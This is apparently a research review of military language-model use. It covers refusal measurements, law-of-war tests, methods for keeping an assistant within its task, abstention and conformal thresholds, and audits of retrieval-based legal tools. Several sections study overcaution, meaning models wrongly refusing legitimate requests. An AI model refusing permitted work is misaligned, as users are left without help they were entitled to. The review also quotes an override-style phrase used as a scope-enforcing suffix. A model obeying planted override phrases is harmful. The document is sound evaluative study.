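The direct military evidence comes from EdgeRunner AI, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) uses 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without AI help. The questions' main author had spent 20 years in Special Forces. Each question had to be realistic, common, and likely to make a model refuse.

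To score each response, a program searches it for phrases such as "I can't". If it finds one, a judge model classifies the response as a refusal, an evasion or an admission that the tested model lacks the information. Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6 percent of the time. Incorrect answers still count as answers.

| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, the starting model | 97.0% | 3.0% |
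| EdgeRunner 20B, tuned from it on military text | 96.7% | 3.0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium, tuned from Mistral Small 3.2 | 33.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, no military tuning | 25.8% | 66.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite, no military tuning | 98.2% | 1.8% |

EdgeRunner 20B, an OpenAI model tuned on military text, differs from its starting model by less than one question in how many it refuses. On a second set of 1,047 machine-written questions, both refused 95.3 percent. This is the clearest case of fine-tuning leaving a model's readiness to refuse almost unchanged, and it conflicts with what Qi and colleagues found in 2023. The very low learning rate EdgeRunner chose may explain the difference, but nobody has tested that.

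The comparison does not show that a better tuning recipe produced the 33.8 percent for EdgeRunner Medium, because FitzGerald and colleagues did not test the untuned Mistral Small 3.2 or any other untuned Mistral model. Public models with no military tuning refused between 25.8 and 98.2 percent of the questions, so the starting model alone could account for the whole difference. The untuned Mistral Small 3.2 could have refused more or fewer questions than EdgeRunner Medium did.

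The veterans chose questions likely to draw refusals, so the 96.7 percent figure does not predict results in ordinary use. A unit that adopts a model tuned on doctrine should still expect it to refuse much as its starting model did. When the company deliberately removed refusals from EdgeRunner 20B, the answer rate rose by 66.5 points. Performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent, and the score on a test of common misconceptions fell by 13 percent.

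### ARMOR 2025 and the rules of war

*ARMOR 2025* tests a model's knowledge of the rules it might help someone break, which refusal rates don't measure. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) built the test at Virginia Tech and posted it in April. It has 519 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories, including civilian harm, proportionality, treatment of detainees, weapons control status and accurate reporting. Each question is based on one of three sources: the Defense Department's manual on the law of war, a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement, and the department's ethics regulation. Commercial models drafted the questions and people checked them.

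One sample question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and destroy a target of significant military value. The correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, and only with feasible precautions.

Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Models did worst on questions about moral duty or the treatment of prisoners. Each question has three options, so guessing would score 33 percent. The questions may be easier than they look, because the correct option is the longest in all three sample questions that Johns and colleagues print.

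Six models refused between 0.4 and 1.7 percent of the questions, and the rest refused none. Johns and colleagues counted any reply that didn't map to A, B or C as a refusal, so a few of these may be formatting failures. Two of the six models refused questions on weapons control status, where words like "engage" seem to have triggered their safety training. The veterans' questions drew more refusals mostly because they were designed differently. Johns and colleagues checked their questions to avoid violent content and asked for only a letter answer, while the veterans tried to provoke refusals.

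ARMOR 2025 tested general-purpose models as released, so it gives no evidence of drift. A developer could use it to look for drift by testing a model before and after military tuning, but it would measure only the model's knowledge of the rules. Johns and colleagues limit their claim to competence at structured judgments. A model can pick the right answer about proportionality and still draft an unlawful plan when asked.

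### Combat and targeting data remain untested

No public study appears to have trained a model on real combat or targeting data and then measured its general conduct, though classified work may exist. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a defense ministry, but only as a hypothetical. EdgeRunner measured its models' refusals, not their honesty or hostility in everyday conversation.

The general experiments don't settle how much damage fine-tuning on lawful targeting material would do. Training on reckless medical advice damaged every model that Schreiber and Goldstein tried, which suggests that training close to the subject of harm is dangerous. But that advice was bad for the person who asked for it. Lawful targeting material is violent, but from its user's point of view it is correct and requested, which makes it more like the insecure code written for teaching, or the proper answers in the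 controls of Domingues and colleagues. Careful targeting data should do little damage if the cause is content that works against the user's interests, but it could do a lot if the cause is violent content itself.

Real combat records contain mistakes, false reports and perhaps unlawful strikes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* advises developers to check that data used near the end of training is correct. For combat records, this would require both factual and legal review.

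A decisive experiment would be inexpensive. A team could fine-tune several copies of one starting model on targeting records and several more on supply records of the same length and format. It would then ask every copy and the starting model the same ordinary questions, once in plain language and once in the format of the training data. A difference between the targeting and supply copies would show the effect of the subject matter. Comparing the targeting copies only with the starting model would confuse that effect with the effect of fine-tuning on any data.

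### Refusals as a hazard and as a limit

Developers of military models regard refusals mainly as a danger. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that soldiers need accurate information when delay can kill, that military action is inherently violent, and that people must study terrorist tactics to defend against them. They want military models built from the start without the training that produces such refusals. But they also say that many safety behaviors, such as those covering harassment and the exposure of personal information, can and should stay. Johns and colleagues, who do not sell a model, agree that a refusal at the wrong moment leaves the operator without help.

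Telling the model that the user is authorized may not prevent refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that four small open models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt claimed legal authority, and the researchers expect military users to see the same effect.

Others see refusals as a way to build legal and ethical limits into the model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90 percent, and some explained which rule the request would break. The framework treats this as a capability worth strengthening but also calls it fragile. On this view, a refusal is a last check when an officer asks for something unlawful and has no lawyer at hand.

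A model's refusal may reflect little legal judgment. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, and they refused 75.4 percent of the time. Most responses discussed reasons the rule might not deserve obedience, but the models usually declined anyway. A refusal that depends so little on whether a rule is legitimate is weak evidence that the request was unlawful.

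That weakens the case for keeping refusals exactly as they are, but it doesn't show that removing them is safe. The veterans' 221 questions are all legitimate by design, and the 322 prompts all seek violations. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the second set and the worst possible score on the first. A commander needs to know whether a model can tell the two kinds of request apart. Testing this requires giving the same model matched pairs of requests, such as a lawful and an unlawful version of the same strike. FitzGerald and colleagues report no test of how their more compliant model handles unlawful requests.

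The stakes are smaller for a bounded task. An assistant that only fills in evacuation requests has no need to discuss targeting, so its developer can train it to decline the subject as out of scope and leave the question of lawfulness to people. The more immediate risk is that it will wrongly refuse requests.

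## Tests of training a model to decline out-of-scope requests

An assistant that fills in evacuation requests may have to decline for three different reasons. It should refuse a request to forge a medical record, which is harmful whoever makes it. If someone asks how long a tourniquet can stay on, it should refer them to a medic, because the question is harmless but outside the task. If a message omits the casualties' nationality, the request is within the task but the assistant has no basis for filling in line 8, so it should leave the line blank and ask for the nationality.

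Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to stay within a task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 97 percent of the veterans' legitimate military questions, but when Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave it a fixed job in *OffTopicEval*, it declined only 57 percent of questions unrelated to that job.

The most dangerous out-of-scope requests are those closely related to the task. Writing a poem on request wastes a little time, but if a soldier asks whether to loosen a tourniquet before the helicopter arrives, somebody may act on the answer within minutes, even though nobody has tested the model on treatment decisions. The answer will read as fluently as the form the model fills in, and no validator can check it.

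A schema alone does not make a model decline out-of-scope requests. If the mask permits only the nine lines of an evacuation request, the model will turn the tourniquet question into an evacuation request with invented grid coordinates. The schema needs a value meaning "not an evacuation request", and the model has to output it when the input is something else.

### How developers make a model decline

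Developers use five main methods:

- Instructions in the prompt describe the task and tell the model to decline everything else. The weights stay the same.
- Fine-tuning on refused examples pairs permitted requests with good answers, and other requests with a fixed sentence such as "I cannot answer that."
- Preference training uses both kinds of response for every request. For a permitted request the answer is the better response and the refusal the worse one, and for an out-of-scope request the order is reversed.
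- Some methods act on internal representations, the numbers a model computes between reading its input and scoring the next token. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and decides whether the model may answer. Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to them to push the model toward declining.
- A separate topic classifier reads each request before the model does and blocks those it scores as off-topic.

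Circuit breakers, another method that acts on internal representations, retrain the model. Let $r_0$ be the original model's representation of a request and $r$ the representation in the model being trained, with $x_a$ a permitted request and $x_r$ a refused one. Training lowers

$$\alpha\,\lVert r_0(x_a) - r(x_a)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\max\{0, \cos(r_0(x_r), r(x_r))\}$$

The first term keeps the model's internal representations of permitted requests unchanged. The second turns its representations of refused requests until they are at right angles to the originals (a cosine of zero). The model then can't answer refused requests sensibly and often repeats the same few words, so an operator would need a program that replaces this output with a clear message.

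### Kinds of request missing from the training data

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared these methods, except steering and the separate classifier, on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In one experiment, they allowed a Mistral model six kinds of text task, such as summarizing and judging the sentiment of reviews. The training examples of requests to refuse came from only two other kinds of task, school maths and working out the result of a described function. The test also included question answering and general requests, such as for recipes, which were in neither group. Every method also used the prompt instruction.

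| Method | Wrongful refusal | Correct decline, kinds in training | Correct decline, kinds absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on refused examples | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning looks excellent if the test contains only familiar kinds of request. On unfamiliar kinds, the fine-tuned model declined less often than the model given only a prompt, though the results varied a lot between categories and the difference may be partly chance. A plausible reason is that the model learned to recognize maths rather than its own task. The probe caught most of the unfamiliar requests but also blocked nearly one in five permitted ones.

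Fine-tuning works better when the refused examples are more varied. In the reverse arrangement, with maths and functions permitted and the six text tasks refused, the fine-tuned model declined 52 percent of the unfamiliar requests and wrongly refused almost nothing. Yunis and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is the best choice when the refused examples are diverse, and that circuit breakers are better when they are not. Circuit breakers are harder to set up because small changes in the number of training steps can greatly change the results.

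Another of their experiments, closer to the tourniquet question, allowed a model to summarize news and nothing else, so requests to summarize other texts were out of scope but similar to the permitted task. Fine-tuning and preference training taught the model to decline these similar requests reliably only if the training data included examples of refusing them. A developer of the evacuation assistant should therefore write examples of refusing questions about tourniquets, painkillers and moving the wounded, not just requests for poems and recipes. This need not take many examples, since most of the methods worked with as few as 128.

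Refusals also weakened when a user first made a permitted request and then an out-of-scope one. Fine-tuning did poorly against this and other tricks. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, but Yunis and colleagues found that no method was close to perfect.

Results are more encouraging when a model is tested on subjects absent from its training. *CantTalkAboutThis*, a 2024 study of dialogue systems, trained a model to stay on topic in some domains and tested it on banking, which was not in the training data. The model recognized at least 98 percent of the off-topic turns in a synthetic test. But a program had generated both the training and the test conversations, so the distractions in the banking test may have been similar to those in training.

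### Disguised requests

Lei and colleagues tested prompt instructions on a larger scale, writing them for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one that schedules medical appointments. Each set listed permitted and forbidden behavior, with a standard reply for out-of-scope requests. Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects in each of three languages. A language model also rewrote the exam questions to look like the assistant's normal business while keeping the underlying question. The table gives the English results for seven of the 26 models.

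| Model | Wrongful refusal | Correct decline, plain off-topic | Correct decline, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 1.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 26.9% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

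With instructions alone, the best commercial models of 2025 kept to their task, while a model small enough to run on a vehicle computer mostly did not. Later models may do better. The test used exam questions disguised as in-scope requests, and their actual subjects were far from the assistant's. It therefore provides little evidence about how models handle requests closer to the assistant's subject, such as a question about a tourniquet, which could seem in scope without any disguise.

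Lei and colleagues score models by the harmonic mean of the rate at which they decline out-of-scope requests and the rate at which they accept legitimate ones. The Mistral model has the highest score in their main comparison of open models, although it turned away more than a quarter of legitimate questions. The two rates need separate limits because, when an evacuation assistant refuses a legitimate request, a casualty waits while someone finds another way to send it.

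Efforts to make a model decline more out-of-scope requests can also sharply increase its wrongful refusals of in-scope ones. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each user's question that began "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt". A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then declined 85.4 percent of disguised out-of-scope requests, up from 4.2 percent, while its wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4 to 1.7 percent. The same sentence raised wrongful refusals from 26 to 63 percent in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and from 3 to 43 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A developer therefore needs to test the fix on each model.

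On the medical scheduling job, activation steering raised the share of disguised requests that an 8-billion-parameter model refused from 0 to 39 percent, but it lowered the share of legitimate questions the model accepted from 77 to 65 percent. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports low rates of wrongful refusal for a calibrated version of the method in models that also read images.

After a model answers one off-topic question, it can become more likely to answer others in the same conversation. When the Llama model acted as a personnel assistant, it declined 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0 percent after it had answered a disguised one earlier in the conversation. A form-filling program can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for every message.

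### A topic classifier in front of the model

Singapore's Government Technology Agency built a filter that works with any language model. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of task descriptions and user requests, half of them off-topic, and trained small classifiers on a subset. The best classifier reads the description and request together and gives a score between 0 and 1. On 17,201 held-out pairs, it caught 99 percent of off-topic requests, and 99 percent of the requests it blocked were off-topic. GPT-4o with only a prompt instruction caught 97 percent, and 94 percent of its refusals were correct. The classifier takes about 0.03 seconds per request on a modest data-center processor.

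Those figures depend on half the requests being off-topic. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 messages on an evacuation channel are off-topic. A classifier that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest would block 9.9 off-topic messages and 9.9 genuine evacuation requests, so half its refusals would be wrong.

The classifier also did worse on requests from another source. Chua and colleagues tested it on a public collection of attempts to make models break their rules, mixed with benign requests. They paired each request with a random task description. The classifier caught 68 percent of the attempts, and it was right about 76 percent of the requests it blocked. A second design caught 84 percent of the attempts even though it had scored slightly lower on the synthetic test, so that test was a poor guide to which classifier to deploy.

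*Fence* (2026) describes a newer set of small filters trained in a similar way. One of them checks both the request and the model's answer against a topic definition, so it could catch an answer that improvises a treatment after a harmless-looking request.

### Questions that lack an answer

When a model withholds a definite answer because a question is missing information, researchers usually call it abstention. The model may say it does not know, point out what is missing or ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out a needed fact, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much of a drug to give it.

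The rate of correct abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. Telling the models when to abstain helped and only slightly increased needless abstention. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, so small differences in the results are unreliable.

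Kirichenko and colleagues followed one open model through its training stages and found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning made it less likely to abstain on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. The military question-answer pairs in SALUTE have the same gap, because all were written to be answerable.

Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem at length and reaching a correct final answer, also lowered abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they came from and found that abstention fell by an average of 24 percent, even on maths and science. The models often invented the missing facts. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention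 stayed flat or fell.

Newer work supports the same conclusion. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in reasoning models than in their instruction-tuned versions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of such models indicate that a problem has no solution, but their replies do not. If that holds for military messages, a probe of those states might detect a missing fact that the model's reply omits. *EARS* (2026) mentions a system that does this for database requests.

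Reasoning has a less consistent effect on staying within a task. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off. With it on, the average rate of declining plain off-topic questions fell from 70 to 50 percent. On disguised requests, however, the 30-billion-weight model's rate rose from 24 to 93 percent. They conclude that reasoning generally makes a model easier to mislead, but a developer would have to test the particular model in both modes.

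### Coverage and selective risk

A system can also decline when it is unsure. Coverage is the share of requests it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the requests it answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) writes these as

$$\text{coverage} = P(g(x)=1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = E[\ell(f(x),y) \mid g(x)=1]$$

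Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The selector $g$ equals 1 if the system answers and 0 if it declines. In practice, $g$ usually compares a confidence score with a threshold.

Suppose a model assigns precedence codes to 1,000 test messages and gets 75 wrong. The following figures are invented.

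| Confidence needed to answer | Messages answered | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 75 | 100% | 7.5% |
| 0.50 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% |

Raising the threshold lowers both numbers. At 0.80, a person handles 200 messages, which avoids 55 errors, but the model would have got the other 145 right. Raising the threshold to 0.95 sends another 300 messages to a person and avoids only 15 more errors.

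Selective risk falls only if the model's errors tend to have low confidence scores. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, a higher threshold would reduce coverage and leave the error rate at 7.5 percent.

A single threshold is also unlikely to catch missing information. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion weights and found that detecting unanswerable questions requires a different signal from detecting wrong answers. A model may be very confident that line 8 is "A" even when the message never mentions nationality.

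### How conformal methods set the threshold

Choosing 0.80 because it worked on a test set gives no guarantee about the next message. Conformal methods add one. The developer collects $n$ calibration messages with known correct answers, separate from the training data, and decides what share $\alpha$ of messages may be both answered and wrong. For each threshold, a program counts the calibration messages, $k$, that the model would answer wrongly. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

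$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With the 1,000 messages above and a limit of 3 percent, the threshold of 0.50 fails because (50 + 1)/1,001 is 5.1 percent, and the threshold of 0.80 passes because (20 + 1)/1,001 is 2.1 percent. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next message being answered wrongly. If that message is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, the chance that it is answered wrongly at the 0.80 threshold is at most 21 in 1,001.

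This limits the share of all messages that the model answers wrongly, not the selective risk, which is the error rate among the messages it answers. A 3 percent limit allows a selective risk of 3.75 percent at 80 percent coverage and 30 percent at 10 percent coverage. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, and aims to limit the selective risk. Both measures are averages, so a system can meet its limit overall while making errors at a much higher rate on one unit's messages.

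The argument assumes that the calibration messages and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Field traffic can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the calibration messages came from exercises with clear radios, and in the field a noisy link drops the "not" from "he's not bleeding badly". The transcript looks normal, and the model answers wrongly with the same confidence as before. The threshold is still 0.80, but the promised 3 percent no longer applies, and the calculation does not detect the change.

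The guarantee can fail even if the messages stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets while changing the temperature and the quantization (the number of digits stored for each weight). These changes altered the scores enough that testing with the same settings used for calibration substantially overstated reliability in use. A developer who calibrates on a data-center machine and then compresses the model for a laptop has to recalibrate using the compressed version.

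Other methods adjust the threshold as feedback arrives, to try to keep up with change. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares conformal methods on streams of questions that switch from one trivia collection to another. Trivia answers are easy to mark, but the correct answer for a precedence code may come from a hospital hours later or not at all.

### No public military test

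There appears to be no public military test of whether a model declines out-of-scope requests, though classified ones may exist. The questions from Johns and colleagues and from the veterans are all ones a model should answer, so a model that answered every request, in scope or not, would get a perfect refusal score.

The nearest thing to such a test is the larger, machine-written set from FitzGerald and colleagues, which contains some unanswerable questions by accident. One asks for the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming a carrier. Models said they lacked the information in 0 to 12.4 percent of their replies, but FitzGerald and colleagues don't report which questions lack an answer, so these rates can't show whether the models abstained on the right ones. gpt-oss-20b refused nearly all of the set on safety grounds and cited missing information in only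 0.3 percent of its replies, so the test can't show whether it would have noticed that no carrier was named.

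## Audits of answers drawn from vetted documents

A soldier who asks how long a tourniquet can stay on needs an answer from the current medical manual, which a schema or a refusal can't provide. Vetted retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to provide it by having the model answer from approved passages and cite them. The permitted sources can be listed in advance, so a bounded task can include questions about doctrine. Much of the best evidence on how well the method works comes from law, where companies sold it as a way to eliminate invented citations and outside researchers then checked the answers.

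### From an approved manual to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, staff choose the documents and record the edition, date, classification and owner of each. Software converts the files to plain text and splits them into passages, because a whole library won't fit in a prompt. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues split 415 public reports on security and geopolitics into 55,353 passages of about 285 tokens on average. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. If one passage gives the time limit for priority patients and the next lists the cases that override it, a search may return only the limit.

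The software then indexes each passage in two ways. A keyword index ranks passages higher when they share rare words with the question, so it works well for call signs, form numbers and place names. For a vector index, a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A soldier who types "stop the bleeding" can therefore find a passage on "hemorrhage control".

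Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings. Solopova and colleagues used a common formula that ignores the raw scores and looks only at each passage's rank:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{60 + \text{keyword rank}} + \frac{1}{60 + \text{vector rank}}$$

A passage ranked fifth by both keyword and vector search scores 2/65 = 0.031. One ranked first by keyword and fortieth by vector scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026, so it places below the passage that both searches rank fairly high. Park and colleagues combined keyword and vector search to gather supporting passages for SALUTE's training answers. Some systems add reranking, in which another model rescores the best candidates, often by reading each one together with the question.

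The program puts the top few passages into the prompt and tells the model to use only those passages, cite one for each claim, and say when the evidence is insufficient. The model then writes the answer. Every step can fail, and software can detect only some of the failures.

| Failure | Where it arises | What a program can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Passage missed | Choice of documents, splitting, search | Nothing in live use; testers need questions whose passages they know |
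| Superseded edition returned | Choice of documents, search | Nearly every case, if each passage carries its edition and status |
| Passage misread | Writing the answer | Some cases, such as a number that appears in no passage |
| Answer supplied from the model's memory | Writing the answer | Claims without a citation |
| Citation that does not support the claim | Citing | Whether the cited passage exists, not whether it supports the claim |

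### Restricting the sources and restricting the answer

Software can fully enforce a restriction on sources. If the index holds only approved documents, the search can't return anything else. A mask on the model's output can also limit citations to the numbers of the passages in the prompt, so the model can't invent one.

No equivalent rule controls what the model writes. Its weights still contain everything it learned in training, and the instruction to use only the passages is just more text in the prompt. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave eleven models harmful questions along with Wikipedia passages. Models frequently added their own knowledge despite instructions to use only the passages, and the share of unsafe answers was nearly the same when the prompt permitted outside knowledge. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test of legal research tools, also found that ChatGPT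 would report that it could not find a particular judgment or law, then answer from its own knowledge.

A designer can enforce a restriction on the answer by not letting the model write free text. The model picks a passage number and the program prints that passage word for word, so the system can't misquote it, though it can still return the wrong passage. The result is a good search engine, but it can't summarize or answer questions directly.

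### Recall, groundedness and correctness

Testers use three measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Retrieval recall is the share of the needed passages that the search returns among its top results:

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{\text{needed passages among the top } k}{\text{all needed passages}}$$

An answer is grounded if the supplied passages support every claim in it, a property many papers call faithfulness. An answer is correct if it is true and answers the question.

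One example is the question of how soon an urgent patient must be evacuated. The current manual sets a limit of one hour, but the collection might also hold an older edition with a limit of two hours (an invented figure).

| Passage supplied | Answer | Needed passage found | Grounded | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current edition | One hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Older edition | Two hours | No | Yes | No |
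| Current edition | Four hours, the limit for priority patients | Yes | No | No |
| A page on radio procedure | One hour, from the model's memory | No | No | Yes |

The two-hour answer would pass any comparison with its source. Intelligence reports create the same problem even when the collection is well maintained. If a patrol checks the wrong bridge and reports that the intended one is free of mines, a model that repeats and cites the report accurately gives a grounded answer that could kill someone. Groundedness makes an answer easier to trace, but only knowledge from outside the document can show that the document is wrong.

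### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

The most careful audit of commercial products is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested three products that draw on legal databases. Two are sold through Westlaw and one by LexisNexis, which had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

The team registered 202 questions publicly before running them, so nobody could pick questions by their results. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that rested on a false premise. People scored every answer by hand. A separate scorer independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grades 85 percent of the time. The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support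 its claim, and as incomplete if the tool refused or gave no source.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| *Share of hallucinated answers involving:* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
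| A reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The team had to infer the causes from the lists of documents each tool displayed. The causes overlap, so the columns don't add up to 100. GPT-4 without documents hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore helped, but by less than the marketing implied. Ask Practical Law AI looks safer than it was because it didn't fully answer most questions. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

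Westlaw's errors came mostly from misreading documents that often seemed relevant. In several cases it stated the opposite of what a court had decided. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. For a military system, this favors short answers that cover one point each.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote hard questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a newer version of its product. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions to three newer legal products and ChatGPT, and practicing lawyers answered the same questions without AI. The legal products' answers were 78 to 81 percent accurate and ChatGPT's were 80 percent accurate. All four scored above the lawyers, but about one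 in five of their answers still fell short. The two studies scored answers differently, so their figures can't be compared to measure progress. Vendors could also withdraw from the Vals AI study before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer.

Evidence from the courts is less encouraging. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), a paper on missing legal authority, cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts don't show how often models hallucinate, and they include matters in which the model was used without retrieval. The paper also describes a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline.

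### Faithfulness scores in 2026

A faithfulness score can be badly misleading as evidence that a system keeps to its documents, though developers often quote it as proof. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), every retrieval method scored between 0.893 and 0.902, with no detectable difference between simple vector search and vector search with reranking. The same model scored 0.978 without any documents, because the scoring software looked for claims that contradicted the supplied passages and there were no passages to contradict.

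Refusals also inflate the faithfulness score. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5-mini became almost perfectly faithful when the prompt told it not to make anything up, but in the same conditions it failed to extract the requested facts because it refused to answer. A buyer should ask for both the faithfulness score and the share of answerable questions that the system answered correctly.

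In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested reading ability with retrieval quality held fixed. They put 1,000 harmless questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models got 4 to 10 percent right with no documents and 82 to 92 percent right with the document that contained the answer. When distracting documents were mixed in, accuracy fell to between 20 and 33 percent. Mixing in distracting documents also limited how much of the useful evidence the models received, so distraction may not explain the whole fall. Still, models small enough to run on a vehicle computer depend heavily on the search returning little besides the right passage.

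### A test on intelligence reports

*GeopoliticalQA* resembles a military intelligence setting, although it uses public reports from think tanks, governments, aid organizations and similar bodies. Solopova and colleagues used a language model to write 5,525 questions with reference answers, then tested search and answering separately.

Keyword search alone placed at least one needed passage in its top ten for 93 to 96 percent of questions, depending on the type of question. Its average recall was 88 percent, compared with 89 percent for the best vector model and 83 to 85 percent for the commercial ones. Among embedding models, which produce the vectors, one with 568 million weights did about as well as one with 8 billion, so good search does not need a data center. These figures somewhat overstate how well keyword search works, because it helped select the passages that the test counts as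 correct. The questions also came from the reports and share their names and terms, which an analyst's questions may not.

Answering questions was harder than finding the right passages. Solopova and colleagues gave six open models the right passages for 250 questions and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers from 1 to 3. They counted any grade below 3 as flawed, even if the fault was minor. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, gave flawed answers to 28 percent of factual questions, 38 percent of comparisons, 47 percent of questions that required an inference, and 70 percent of questions about risk. If search failures and answering failures are independent, about 67 percent of factual questions (0.93 × 0.72) would get both a relevant passage and a flawless answer.

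The 70 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from roughly eleven questions. The 250 questions kept the proportions of the full set, in which about 4 percent concern risk. GPT-5.4 also judged 8 percent of the reference answers unfaithful, and three human graders, all authors or their colleagues, gave identical scores only 63 percent of the time. The overall order, with factual questions easiest and judgments about risk hardest, is more trustworthy than any single percentage because it agrees with the smaller models' results. Newer models might do better.

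### Superseded doctrine

Software can exclude an old manual if someone marks it as superseded, and the filter should act before the search. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool filtered later, by hiding citations to overruled cases after the model had written its answer. In many instances, the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any source, so a reader could not trace the false claim.

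Filtering out superseded editions doesn't remove every outdated rule. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. The military equivalent would be a current manual with a "summary of changes" that mentions the old two-hour limit. That passage would pass the filter, and the model would have to distinguish the old limit from the current one. Local orders can also replace a single paragraph of a manual that otherwise stays in force, which a flag on the whole document can't represent.

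*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should check whether a cited source has authority for the claim on the relevant date and in the relevant jurisdiction, not only whether the source exists. A doctrine assistant needs much the same test, checking edition and command instead of date and jurisdiction.

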